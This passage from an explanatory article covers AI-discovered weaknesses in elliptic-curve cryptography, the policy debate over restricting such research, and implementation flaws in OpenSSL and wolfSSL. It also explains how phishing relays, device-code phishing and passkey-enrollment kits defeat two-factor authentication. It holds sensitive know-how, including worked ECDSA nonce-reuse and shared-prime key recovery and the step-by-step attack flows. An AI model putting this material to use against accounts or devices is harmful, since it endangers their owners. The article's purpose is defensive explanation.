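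A weakness in P-256 is therefore likely. The evidence for a weakness in Curve25519 is thinner, since it rests mostly on Valsorda's reading of the advisory and an anonymous source.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, and he gave engineers broader advice that covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". But *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that RSA is not affected. Prince may know more than he can say, but he did not explain why he included RSA. His advice makes sense for planning whether or not RSA is affected, because a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

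Suspicion of P-256 is much older than the December warning. The curve's equation contains a constant derived from a "seed" number, which the NSA supplied without explaining where it came from. Critics worried that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. An NSA employee remembered the seeds coming from a joke phrase, so earlier searchers looked for one. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he reproduced the result.

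An ordinary random source makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but a randomly chosen curve can still have a weakness that nobody planted. Wang suspects that the NSA has known about the new weakness since at least 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list for top-secret information. He offers no direct evidence, and the agency could have had other reasons to prefer a larger curve.

### What it would cost to attack a weaker curve

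Nobody has published a figure for the remaining strength of P-256 or any other affected curve. int08h jokes that AI has reduced 2^128 to 2^64, but also says that no public paper gives an answer.

The table below shows how much the answer matters. The three weaker curves are hypothetical. A few hundred high-end graphics cards could perform very roughly 10^12 curve operations a second. The last column assumes a thousand times that computing power, on the scale of the largest AI data centres.

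| Security | Operations needed | At 10^12 a second | At 10^15 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits, as designed | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^19 years | 10^16 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years | 40 million years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years | 38 years |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days | 19 minutes |

Cryptographers would consider a curve with 100 bits of security broken, but it would still protect a camera. At 80 bits, a government with custom chips might recover a few important keys. At 60 bits, a criminal group could rent the necessary hardware. In 2009, researchers in Lausanne used a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to solve the problem on a small curve, which takes about 2^56 steps. If Whitehouse is right about cybercriminals, the 60-bit row does not describe the new attack, but any other row could.

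An attacker can also reuse some work across victims, because all devices using P-256 share the same curve and starting point. With the published collision method, points saved while finding one key help to find the next, so recovering 10,000 keys takes about 100 times as much work as recovering one. Nobody has said whether the new attack allows the same reuse, or whether it requires anything besides a public key.

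### Where connected devices use elliptic curves

Most connected devices use elliptic curves for several purposes, and recovering a private key would help an attacker far more for some of these purposes than for others.

| Use | Usual curve | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| TLS key exchange | Curve25519 or P-256, often with ML-KEM | The contents of one connection, including a recorded one |
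| TLS certificates | P-256, though many use RSA | The ability to impersonate a company's server |
| Passkeys | P-256 | The owner's login at one service |
| Bluetooth pairing | P-256, or P-192 in some older devices | The key that protects traffic between two paired devices |
| Matter | P-256 | Control of smart-home devices |
| WPA3 | P-256 | The ability to test Wi-Fi passwords offline, at a high cost per guess |
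| Firmware signatures | P-256 or Curve25519, though many manufacturers use RSA | The ability to sign malicious software for every device that trusts the key |

The TLS 1.3 specification normally requires support for P-256 for key agreement and signatures, and recommends Curve25519 for key agreement. An attacker would have to break each connection separately. A hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, protects the traffic even if the curve is broken.

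The hybrid does not protect the server's signature. An attacker who recovered the private key behind a server's certificate could pose as that server. A certificate authority's private key would be much more useful, because the attacker could use it to issue certificates in any company's name. Hurst warns that giving devices a new, safer authority does not help while they still trust the old one. This is a particular problem for a camera whose list of trusted authorities never changes.

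Most passkeys use P-256, although the web standard for passkeys, WebAuthn, lets a service and a device choose among several signature algorithms. An attacker who calculated a passkey's private key could sign a login challenge without the owner's phone, fingerprint or PIN.

To do that, an attacker would first need the passkey's public key, which is not normally visible to strangers. The phone sends it to the service when the owner creates the passkey, and the service keeps it. The attacker might steal it from the service's database or decrypt a recording of the connection. Even a recording of an ordinary login could be enough, because a P-256 signature and the data it covers narrow the public key down to a few candidates. Each passkey works at only one service, so the attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every account.

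Authenticator app codes depend on a shared symmetric secret, not on elliptic curves, so a break in P-256 would not let an attacker calculate them directly. But the service usually sends that secret over TLS during setup, and an attacker who recorded and decrypted that traffic would have the secret. Codes are also vulnerable to phishing, which is already common. Replacing passkeys with codes because of the December warning would therefore make most people less safe.

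Since Bluetooth 4.2, low-energy devices have been able to pair using P-256. Someone in radio range who recorded the pairing could calculate the shared key and read later traffic, such as what the owner types on a wireless keyboard. They might also be able to impersonate one of the devices. Some older Bluetooth devices use P-192, which was designed to provide only 96 bits of security. Others pair without elliptic curves, often with much weaker protection.

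The Matter smart-home standard uses the elliptic curve P-256 for the initial PIN exchange, later connections and certificates. An attacker who had the private key that signs a home's certificates could add their own controller and unlock the front door. They would also need a way to reach the home network, such as another device they had already taken over. Matter offers no alternative curve, so a lock manufacturer cannot simply switch to another.

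**WPA3** requires support for P-256, but breaking that curve would help an attacker less here than elsewhere. WPA3 turns each possible password into a different point on the curve, so an attacker testing guesses against a recorded handshake would have to solve a new discrete logarithm problem for each one, although they could save some work by solving many together. If each solution took days, even a weak password might survive.

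Manufacturers choose their own signature method for firmware. MCUboot, open-source startup software for small devices, supports RSA and signatures based on the elliptic curves P-256 and Curve25519. The public key is normally stored in every device, so an attacker can get it by buying a device. An attacker who derived the private key from it would still need a way to deliver a malicious update, but that one key might cover an entire product line for many years.

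An attacker who had the resources to recover only a few keys would have little reason to choose one household's passkey, because the keys of a firmware manufacturer or a certificate authority would give access to far more devices.

### Arguments about secrecy and restrictions on research

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and do not plan to publish their methods. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Replacing an elliptic curve takes much longer, and some devices cannot replace theirs at all. Publishing the method could therefore help attackers years before most owners had a defence.

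According to the New York Times, US officials' main fear is that a country such as China could use enormous computing resources to find the same weakness and then decrypt data it has stolen over about the past 15 years. VandeHei reports that officials also fear China could steal the companies' work.

But secrecy makes it harder for device makers to protect their customers. A manufacturer designing a lock today doesn't know how long P-256 will remain usable, or whether P-384 is a safe temporary replacement. Independent cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurances about other algorithms. The companies could name the affected curves and give a rough estimate of their strength without publishing the method. That would tell rivals more precisely where to look, but newspapers have already pointed them towards elliptic curves.

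The secret may not last long, because other AI developers could soon find the same weaknesses. The companies say they found them separately, and the New York Times reports that the discoveries were only about a month apart.

The NSA has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, and that new rules could require security clearances and let the government see findings first. The NSA is considering limits on how commercial AI users search for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One US official told the New York Times that the agency did not believe it had legal authority to impose binding restrictions.

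Supporters of such limits can argue that a small, vetted group is less likely to leak a dangerous method, and that safeguards on commercial models make it harder for criminals to reproduce one. Even a year's delay would give companies time to protect their most important systems.

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts have made similar objections. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

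The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If it saw every new weakness first, it might be tempted to keep some for its own use. The agency denies slowing technology down and says it is working with the companies on defence.

Earlier attempts to control cryptography had limited success. In the 1990s, the US treated strong encryption software as a munition. The engineer Phil Karn could export a printed book containing encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk.

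A broad pause would also stop some of the tests that the replacement algorithms need. In late November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. His examples included lattice problems, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a report in The Information quoted by int08h. Governments want everyone to move to these standards quickly, and a serious flaw would be much easier to deal with before manufacturers have built the algorithms into millions of devices.

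## Errors in the software that carries out encryption

AES, ML-KEM and P-256 are mathematical designs, and a camera needs code to carry them out. Most manufacturers don't write all of that code themselves but use a library, a ready-made collection of code. OpenSSL is common on servers and routers, while wolfSSL is smaller and suits cheap devices. An error in the library can expose a device's data even if the design has no mathematical weakness. The code may skip a check, mishandle memory, use poor random numbers, or leak a secret through how long it runs or how much power it uses.

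### Skipped checks

An attacker who alters an encrypted message has to guess a new authentication tag for it. This should be impractical with a 16-byte tag, which has 2^128 possible values. But in 2026 OpenSSL and wolfSSL both corrected the same error in code that reads a common format for encrypted files and email. The libraries read the tag's length from the message itself and accepted a length of one byte, which left only 256 possible values. OpenSSL (2026) disclosed its version of the error in June, and wolfSSL includes its own in a public list of vulnerabilities.

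A more serious flaw in wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194, let attackers forge certificates. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that the library used the signature method named in a certificate to decide how to hash it, and the type of the authority's key to decide how to check the signature, but never confirmed that the two matched. With certain mismatches, wolfSSL skipped the hash, so the signature no longer depended on the certificate's contents. An attacker who knew only an authority's public key could then make a certificate in any company's name and pose as its server without solving the elliptic-curve problem.

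The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects versions from 3.12.0, released in 2017, until 5.9.1, which corrects it. Only builds that support ordinary elliptic-curve signatures along with either EdDSA or ML-DSA are at risk, so adding ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, could make a device vulnerable. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* reports that the car, aviation and electricity industries use wolfSSL, as do many small connected devices.

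wolfSSL's new post-quantum code had a skipped check of its own. After a device decrypts an ML-KEM message, it encrypts the result again and compares it with what it received, to catch altered messages. On some Intel and AMD processors, wolfSSL compared only the first 1,536 of 1,568 bytes. By sending about 350 altered messages and observing which ones the device accepted, an attacker could recover the private key with a success rate of about 98%. TLS normally uses a new ML-KEM key for each connection, so the flaw mainly endangered products that reuse one.

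Similar errors became public in October. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a critical flaw in wolfSSH, a library for remote login to devices. An attacker on the network path could replace a server's key with one on a different elliptic curve and still pass the signature check. *TLS Flaws Found in GoAhead Web Server* (Kovacs, 2026) reports three flaws in software that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. One let the server accept client certificates that their issuer had cancelled, and another exposed some encrypted sessions to eavesdroppers.

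### Memory errors

OpenSSL and wolfSSL are written mostly in C, which leaves programmers to track how much memory each piece of data occupies. The best-known failure to do so is Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014. An optional feature of TLS let one side send a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private key.

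Writing too much data can be worse than reading too much, because it may let attackers run their own code. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-15467, which OpenSSL corrected in January. Encrypted messages include a starting value for the cipher. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size space without checking that it fitted, so a value that was too long overwrote neighbouring memory. This happened before OpenSSL checked the authentication tag, so the attacker needed no key. The flaw is in the code for encrypted files and email, which ordinary TLS connections do not use, but some devices receive firmware updates in the same format.

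### Random numbers that repeat

A private key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to generate it. A router starting for the first time may have almost no unpredictable data to use, because it has no keyboard or mouse and runs the same software as every other unit. If it generates an RSA key at that moment, its first prime may be the same as another router's. Small differences in timing may then make the two routers' random numbers diverge before they generate their second primes.

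Suppose the two public keys are 10,403 and 10,807. Factoring either one alone is hard when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, but finding their greatest common divisor is easy. Euclid's method repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder:

10,807 − 10,403 = 404

10,403 − 25 × 404 = 303

404 − 303 = 101

Since 101 divides 303 exactly, it is the shared prime. Dividing each key by 101 gives the other primes, 103 and 107, which let the attacker compute both private keys. For real 2048-bit keys, this takes a fraction of a millisecond, whereas factoring one key alone takes about 2^112 operations.

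Nadia Heninger and colleagues tested this on the whole internet in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, published in 2012. They collected millions of public keys and used a fast method to find common divisors without comparing every pair. This revealed the private RSA keys of 0.5% of the servers and devices that used TLS, most of them routers, firewalls and similar network devices. An eavesdropper with no special skill or AI could have done the same.

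Signatures need fresh random numbers too. To sign a message with the usual elliptic-curve method, ECDSA, a device with private key a picks a new random number k. It computes the point kG and takes its horizontal coordinate, r. If h is the hash of the message, the other half of the signature is

s = (h + ra) / k

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n, the number of points that G generates. One signature gives the attacker one equation with two unknowns, a and k. If the device uses the same k for a second message, r is also the same, and subtracting one equation from the other cancels the term ra:

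s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / k

The attacker knows everything here except k, and can then solve for the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

a = (s₁k − h₁) / r

On the 19-entry curve from the previous section, let the private key a be 7 and k be 4. The point 4G is (3, 1), so r is 3. Messages with hashes 11 and 3 get s values of 8 and 6. The attacker computes k = (11 − 3) / (8 − 6) = 4, and then a = (8 × 4 − 11) / 3 = 7.

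In 2010, hackers found that Sony had signed PlayStation 3 software with the same k every time, which let them calculate a private key that Sony used to approve programs. Heninger and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with DSA, an older signature method with nearly the same algebra, and recovered the keys of about 1% of the devices that accepted remote logins over SSH. EdDSA avoids the problem by computing k from the message and a secret value, so different messages get different values of k even if the device generates poor random numbers.

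### Leaks through timing and power

A program can also leak a secret while computing the right answer. When a camera calculates aG by doubling and adding points, the simplest code performs an addition only for the bits of a that are 1. An attacker who can see when those additions happen can read off the private key. The additions may show up in the device's power use or radio emissions, and the total running time reveals roughly how many there were. Cryptographers call these leaks side channels.

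Even a small timing leak can expose a private key. stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* lists a September 2026 flaw in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve signature standard. The time it took to sign depended slightly on k, the secret random number generated for each signature. An attacker who measured these times over many signatures could calculate the private key. The flaw has a severity score of only 3.7 out of 10.

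Error messages can leak information in a similar way. If a device reports one error for badly formed RSA data and another for a bad message, an attacker can send many altered messages and use the replies to decrypt a message they recorded earlier. The OpenSSL project fixed a flaw of this kind in June, but considered it very unlikely that any real application exposed it.

Programmers prevent most timing leaks with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is. Power use is harder to hide, but an attacker needs a device at hand to measure it. A device identical to the target may be enough. In 2016, a team including Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir measured a Philips Hue bulb's power use with inexpensive equipment and extracted the key that protected firmware updates. Every bulb of that type shared the key, so the team could make malicious firmware that other people's bulbs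 would accept.

### What AI has found in OpenSSL and wolfSSL

OpenSSL is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so it is a good test of whether AI can find errors that people miss. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL corrected twelve vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system built by the security company AISLE. AISLE sells this kind of analysis, but OpenSSL's advisory credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve. Another researcher had independently reported one of them. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that three of the errors entered the code between 1998 and 2000.

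OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws as high severity (the overflow described above), one as moderate and ten as low. Several could only crash a program, and none let an eavesdropper decrypt an ordinary TLS connection. But a flaw rated low can still be dangerous in some products. One was in a command-line tool for signing files. With certain signature methods, including ML-DSA, the tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file but reported success. If a manufacturer both signed and checked its firmware with this tool, an attacker could have altered anything after the first 16 megabytes undetected.

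AISLE found five of the seven vulnerabilities that OpenSSL corrected in April. An Anthropic researcher reported one of them 63 days after AISLE did. The June release corrected 18 more, and the security company Calif.io, working with Claude and Anthropic, found the most serious one. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports roughly a dozen more in September. By November, stack.watch counted 68 vulnerabilities published in OpenSSL in 2026, compared with 18 in all of 2025. The code has probably not become much worse in a year, so the increase mainly reflects better searching.

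Claude also found the certificate flaw in wolfSSL. The company, also called wolfSSL, writes in *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* that the model's findings led to eight published vulnerabilities. It was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, none of which had found them. This is stronger evidence than an AI company's praise for its own product, because wolfSSL had little to gain from admitting that its tests had missed a critical error. The serious flaws in the next release, 5.9.2, were narrower, and wolfSSL says they mainly affected one programming interface or features that are off by default.

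Defenders found these flaws and reported them privately. An attacker with an equally good model could have searched the same public code. AISLE and Anthropic both found one of the errors, which shows that separate AI systems can find the same flaw within weeks. A library's long record of expert review is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

### Why a patch can fix the code but not the mathematics

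wolfSSL corrected the certificate flaw one day after Anthropic reported it and released the new version 13 days after the report. The programmers only had to restore a check that should have been there. A corrected camera still uses the same curve, keys and message formats, so it can talk to servers that have not changed at all.

A mathematical weakness in an algorithm affects every correct implementation of it. If an attacker can calculate a from aG, better code for computing aG doesn't help. Both ends of a connection have to switch to a different algorithm, with new certificates and keys. This takes time even for Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin reports that they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

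But a patch does not always protect a device. A router with a predictable RSA key keeps that key after an update repairs its random number generator, unless the update also makes the router generate a new key. A corrected library protects a camera only after the manufacturer includes it in a firmware update and the camera installs that update. OpenSSL offers fixes for its old versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 only to customers who pay for premium support, so a manufacturer still using either version may have no free way to patch it.

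### Formally verified cryptographic code

Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that it behaves correctly on all inputs, with another program checking every step of the proof. The ML-KEM error in wolfSSL illustrates the difference. A test that alters a message at random will almost always change something in the first 1,536 bytes, so the faulty comparison will reject the message and pass the test. An attempted proof would fail, because it also has to cover messages that differ only in the last 32 bytes.

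To verify a cipher, researchers first write a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the code should compute. They then prove that the code always produces the specified result. For HACL*, a verified library whose code Firefox and the Linux kernel use, they also proved that the code never reads or writes outside its own memory, and that secrets do not affect its sequence of steps or the memory addresses it uses. These proofs rule out memory errors and the most common timing leaks. Chrome uses verified arithmetic from another project, Fiat-Crypto, for P-256 and Curve25519.

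These guarantees cover only what the specification describes. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2 called KRACK, even though other researchers had proved the Wi-Fi handshake secure years earlier. The proof was correct, but it did not describe when a device should start using a key. An attacker could replay one handshake message to make a phone reinstall a key and reuse values that should never repeat.

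Hardware can break an assumption that the proof depends on. In 2022, researchers used an attack called Hertzbleed to show that some Intel and AMD processors change speed depending on the data they handle, so code that always performs the same steps can still take different amounts of time. A proof about software also doesn't cover power use, and it depends on the assumption that the device's random numbers are unpredictable.

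The code surrounding the cryptographic arithmetic is often the weakest part. wolfSSL's certificate flaw was in the code that decides which signature check to run, so a proof covering only the elliptic-curve arithmetic would have missed it. Verifying all the surrounding code has been too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years. At the same rate, wolfSSL's roughly two million lines would take about 4,600 person-years.

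AI should greatly reduce this work, because a proof checker rejects wrong attempts and a model can keep trying without anyone reading its failures. AI's lattice results and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with computer-checked proofs. Those are mathematical theorems, however, and a proof about a working library must also account for memory, compilers and many kinds of processor. Even if AI cut the work to a hundredth of seL4's rate, verifying all of wolfSSL would take 46 person-years. A manufacturer could start with the code that checks certificates and firmware signatures, which is far smaller. People would still need to read the specification closely, since a proof checker cannot check whether it describes what they want.

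## How attackers get past two-factor authentication

Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who logs in as a camera's owner. If the attacker already knows the password, the account depends on its second factor. Most attackers steal a session token, persuade someone to reset the account, or get the owner to supply the login code rather than trying to guess it.

### What each kind of second factor proves

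A code sent by text message proves that the person logging in can read messages sent to the owner's phone number. That person may not have the owner's phone, because a mobile company can move the number to another SIM card.

An authenticator app needs no phone number. It computes

code = F(K, ⌊t/30⌋) mod 1,000,000

where K is the shared secret, t is the time in seconds and F is a function that hashes the two into a large number. The brackets mean that the app drops the fraction. A correct code proves that someone has just read it from a device that holds K. But the formula doesn't include the name of the site asking for the code, so the same code works whoever passes it on.

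With push approval, the service sends a prompt to the owner's phone and the owner taps a button to approve the login. The tap proves that someone with the phone approved a login, but not that they started it. Attackers with a stolen password have exploited this by trying to log in repeatedly, which triggers new prompts, until the owner approved one. Many services now display a number on the login screen that the owner must enter on the phone, which makes it much harder to approve a stranger's login by accident.

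A hardware security key is a small device that holds a private key and uses it to sign login challenges. A passkey uses the same protocol, but is usually stored on a phone or computer and often syncs to the owner's other devices through an Apple or Google account. In both cases, the signature proves possession of the private key and is valid for only one site. If the owner has to unlock the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, it provides two factors by itself and can replace the password.

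| Method | What it proves to the service | Can a fake site relay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Someone can read messages to the owner's number | Yes |
| App code | Someone has just read the code from the owner's app | Yes |
| Push approval | Someone with the owner's phone approved a login | Yes |
| Hardware key | Someone used the owner's key on this site | No |
| Passkey | Someone unlocked and used the owner's passkey on this site | No |

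### How a fake site relays a login

A fake login page can relay whatever a device's owner types to the real site. Suppose a camera owner follows a link in a message about "unusual activity" and reaches a copy of the camera company's login page. When the owner enters a password, the attacker's server enters it on the real site. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too. The owner reads the code from an authenticator app and types it in, and the attacker's server submits it within a second or so. The real site then issues a session token to the attacker.

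A code that expires after 30 seconds does little to stop this. Number matching doesn't stop it either, because the fake page can show the owner the number from the real login screen.

TLS works correctly throughout. The fake site has a valid certificate for its own name, and the attacker's server has an encrypted connection to the real site. TLS guarantees that the owner has reached the site named in the address bar, but not that it is the site the owner meant to visit.

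Criminals can rent this kind of relay. One service, Tycoon 2FA, cost $350 a month and accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025, CyberScoop reports. Microsoft linked it to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. In March 2026, Microsoft worked with Europol and other companies to disrupt the service, which had let even less skilled attackers get past two-factor authentication (Microsoft, 2026).

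Brett Winterford of the login company Okta told SC Media that some AI tools can build the entire front end of a phishing site in seconds.

### Where a passkey stops the relay

When the owner creates a passkey for a camera account at homecam.example, the phone stores the private key with the site's name, and the company keeps the public key. A later login works like this:

1. The site sends the browser a random challenge.
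2. The browser writes a short record, C, containing the challenge and the address of the page that requested the signature. It takes the address from its own connection, not from anything the page claims.
3. The phone looks for a passkey for that site and asks the owner to unlock it.
4. The phone prepares its own data, D, which includes a hash of the site's name and a note that the owner unlocked the passkey. It then computes

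signature = Sign(a, D ‖ H(C))

Here a is the private key, H is a hash function and ‖ means the phone joins the two pieces of data. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that C contains the site's address and the challenge it just sent.

Now suppose the owner is on a fake page at homecam-help.example. The attacker's server can fetch a real challenge and pass it to the owner's browser. But if the fake page requests the homecam.example passkey, the browser blocks the request, because a page can only request passkeys for its own domain. If the page requests a passkey for homecam-help.example instead, the phone finds none.

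Even if a faulty browser produced a signature, C would contain the fake site's address, so the real site would reject the signature. The attacker couldn't replace the address afterwards, because that would change H(C) and invalidate the signature.

Passkeys work even if the owner doesn't notice the attack. A caller who perfectly imitates the company's support staff can persuade people to read out a code. This doesn't work with a passkey, because people can't read out its signature and their browsers won't produce one for the wrong site. When the owner logs in on a computer using a passkey on their phone, the two devices also check by Bluetooth that they are near each other, so a distant attacker can't simply send the owner a QR code to scan.

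Passkey protection depends on the browser correctly identifying the site. An attacker who could forge the real site's certificate and redirect the owner's traffic could relay a passkey login too. A practical break of P-256, the elliptic curve most passkeys use, would also undermine them.

### How much protection each method gives

Google measured how well different login checks stopped real attackers in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler and colleagues, 2019). The study covered more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asked for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers counted how often the attacker failed to provide it. Google's summary of the results gives these rates:

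| Extra proof | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

All three stopped every attempt by simple automated programs. Google also told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys.

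Microsoft's figures for ordinary two-factor authentication look better. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts with suspicious activity and reviewed a sample by hand to see which ones attackers had taken over. From this they estimated that a second factor reduced the risk of takeover by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56%, or about 69-fold, for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Authenticator apps did better than text messages.

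These percentages reflect the attackers of the time, many of whom tried a stolen password and gave up when the site asked for a code. A highly capable AI attacker could target each owner as carefully as attackers once targeted only a few people, so Google's column for targeted attacks is the better guide. Even those figures may be too optimistic for codes and prompts, because Google collected its data before relay services became common. The result for security keys should hold up better because it depends on how the protocol works rather than how hard attackers tried.

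### Stolen tokens, hijacked numbers and help desks

A session token usually works for anyone who has it. An attacker who copies one from a phone, a browser or a company's records can use the account without a password or second factor, even if the owner logged in with a passkey. In October 2023, attackers used stolen credentials to open customer support files at Okta. Some of the files contained session tokens, and The Record reports that the affected customers included 1Password and Cloudflare. Services can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly. They can also tie each token to a private key that stays on the owner's device, as Google's Device Bound Session Credentials do, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.

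Attackers can get text-message codes through a "SIM swap", in which they persuade the mobile company to move the victim's phone number to their own SIM card. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton tried this on 50 of their own prepaid accounts with five US mobile companies and succeeded 39 times. They also found 17 websites where control of the phone number was enough to take over an account, because the site would reset the password by text message. US regulators adopted stricter rules for mobile companies in 2023.

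An attacker can get past a good second factor with one call that persuades a company's help desk to reset it. In a 2025 lawsuit, the cleaning products company Clorox alleged that its contractor Cognizant gave a caller passwords and reset the second factor without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility. A camera owner who has lost a phone depends on a similar process, in which the camera company has to decide whether the person asking for access is really the owner.

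### Device-code logins and Kali365

Typing on a smart TV is awkward, so many services let people log in with a device code. The TV requests a short code from the service and displays it. The owner enters the code on a phone or computer, logs in there and approves the request, and the service sends the TV its tokens.

In device-code phishing, the attacker's computer takes the place of the TV. The attacker requests a code and sends it to the victim with an excuse, such as a shared document. The victim enters the code on the service's real website and logs in as usual. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains that the code isn't tied to the device the victim is using, so the service gives the attacker's computer access.

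A passkey doesn't prevent this attack if the service accepts device codes. The victim is on the correct site, so the passkey signs the challenge, but the victim has misunderstood which device they are approving.

Kali365, a phishing service for Microsoft 365 accounts, used both device codes and relays. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned in May that the service gave people with little technical skill AI-written messages and ready-made campaigns. Its customers stole access tokens, which let them into victims' email, files and Teams chats, and refresh tokens, which they could exchange for new access tokens without another login.

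The security company SpyCloud found thousands of victims in just over three months, 55% to 60% of them in the United States. Most were small and medium-sized businesses. About 500 attackers each paid $250 a month for the service, and by late March they were capturing 300 to 500 logins a day through device codes alone. One feature deleted security warnings from the victim's mailbox before the victim could see them. Changing the password didn't remove the intruder, because the stolen tokens could keep working until someone revoked them.

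On the day of the FBI's warning, Kali365's operators announced that they were closing, but the thefts continued under other names. In late November, the researcher Newton Paul counted 147 active control panels for a successor, Nova, according to ThreatRoundup's *Kali365 Never Died* (2026). Arctic Wolf's *From Token Bingo to MAX Takeover* reports that the original operator has also moved beyond Microsoft accounts to services including Okta.

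A rival service, EvilTokens, compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations between February and September. Its AI assistant read each stolen mailbox and identified who in the company could transfer money. Device codes normally expire after 15 minutes, but the attackers generated them automatically on demand, which Microsoft says helped raise the success rate. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced in September that the company and its partners had disrupted the service.

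These services mainly targeted businesses, but few people block device-code logins on their personal accounts. An intruder who gets into someone's email can often reset the password of any other account that uses that address, including a camera account.

### Intruders who add their own passkey

An attacker with temporary access to an account can try to make that access permanent by registering another way to log in. A kit called iAuthFlow v2 automates this. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) examines the seller's demonstration on a test Gmail account. The kit costs $10,000, and the seller also advertises versions for Microsoft, LinkedIn and iCloud.

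The test account already had a passkey, but Google also offered to accept an authenticator code. The person playing the victim chose the code, and the kit relayed it. Within six seconds of the login, the kit had registered its own passkey. The account owner then changed the password, which ended the intruder's session, but the intruder used the new passkey to get back in.

Abnormal AI did not run the kit and reports no victims, so the evidence is a demonstration by someone trying to sell the kit. The method is plausible, though, because changing a password does not delete passkeys. The method also shows why adding a passkey to an account is not enough by itself. An attacker can use the weakest login method the account still accepts, so the owner has to turn off the methods a fake site can relay.

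Another campaign used passkeys mainly as a pretext. Since May, callers posing as company IT staff have told employees they urgently need to set up or update a passkey. Microsoft (2026) found that the callers then directed people to a relay site or a device-code login. Once inside, the attackers registered their own phone number or authenticator app. Over several hours or days, they copied documents from SharePoint and OneDrive, and in some cases email. They usually took fewer than 1,000 items an hour, probably to make the activity look normal. Microsoft has not said how many accounts or organisations they compromised.

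In one case, the attackers completed the second-factor check one minute after their first login attempt. By the fourth minute, they had opened the victim's profile, security settings and list of applications.

*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026), Okta's account of similar calls beginning in April, describes a kit that lets an operator choose which page the victim sees during the call. If Microsoft asks for a text-message code, the operator shows a page that requests one. If Microsoft sends a push prompt, the page displays the number to enter. The victim is then told to save a "recovery key" made of random words, which real passkeys don't involve. Bordjiba thinks this fake passkey setup keeps the victim busy while the attacker registers a real passkey. Microsoft's email about the new passkey then looks like confirmation that the setup worked. Okta had not itself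 seen Microsoft accounts compromised in this way.
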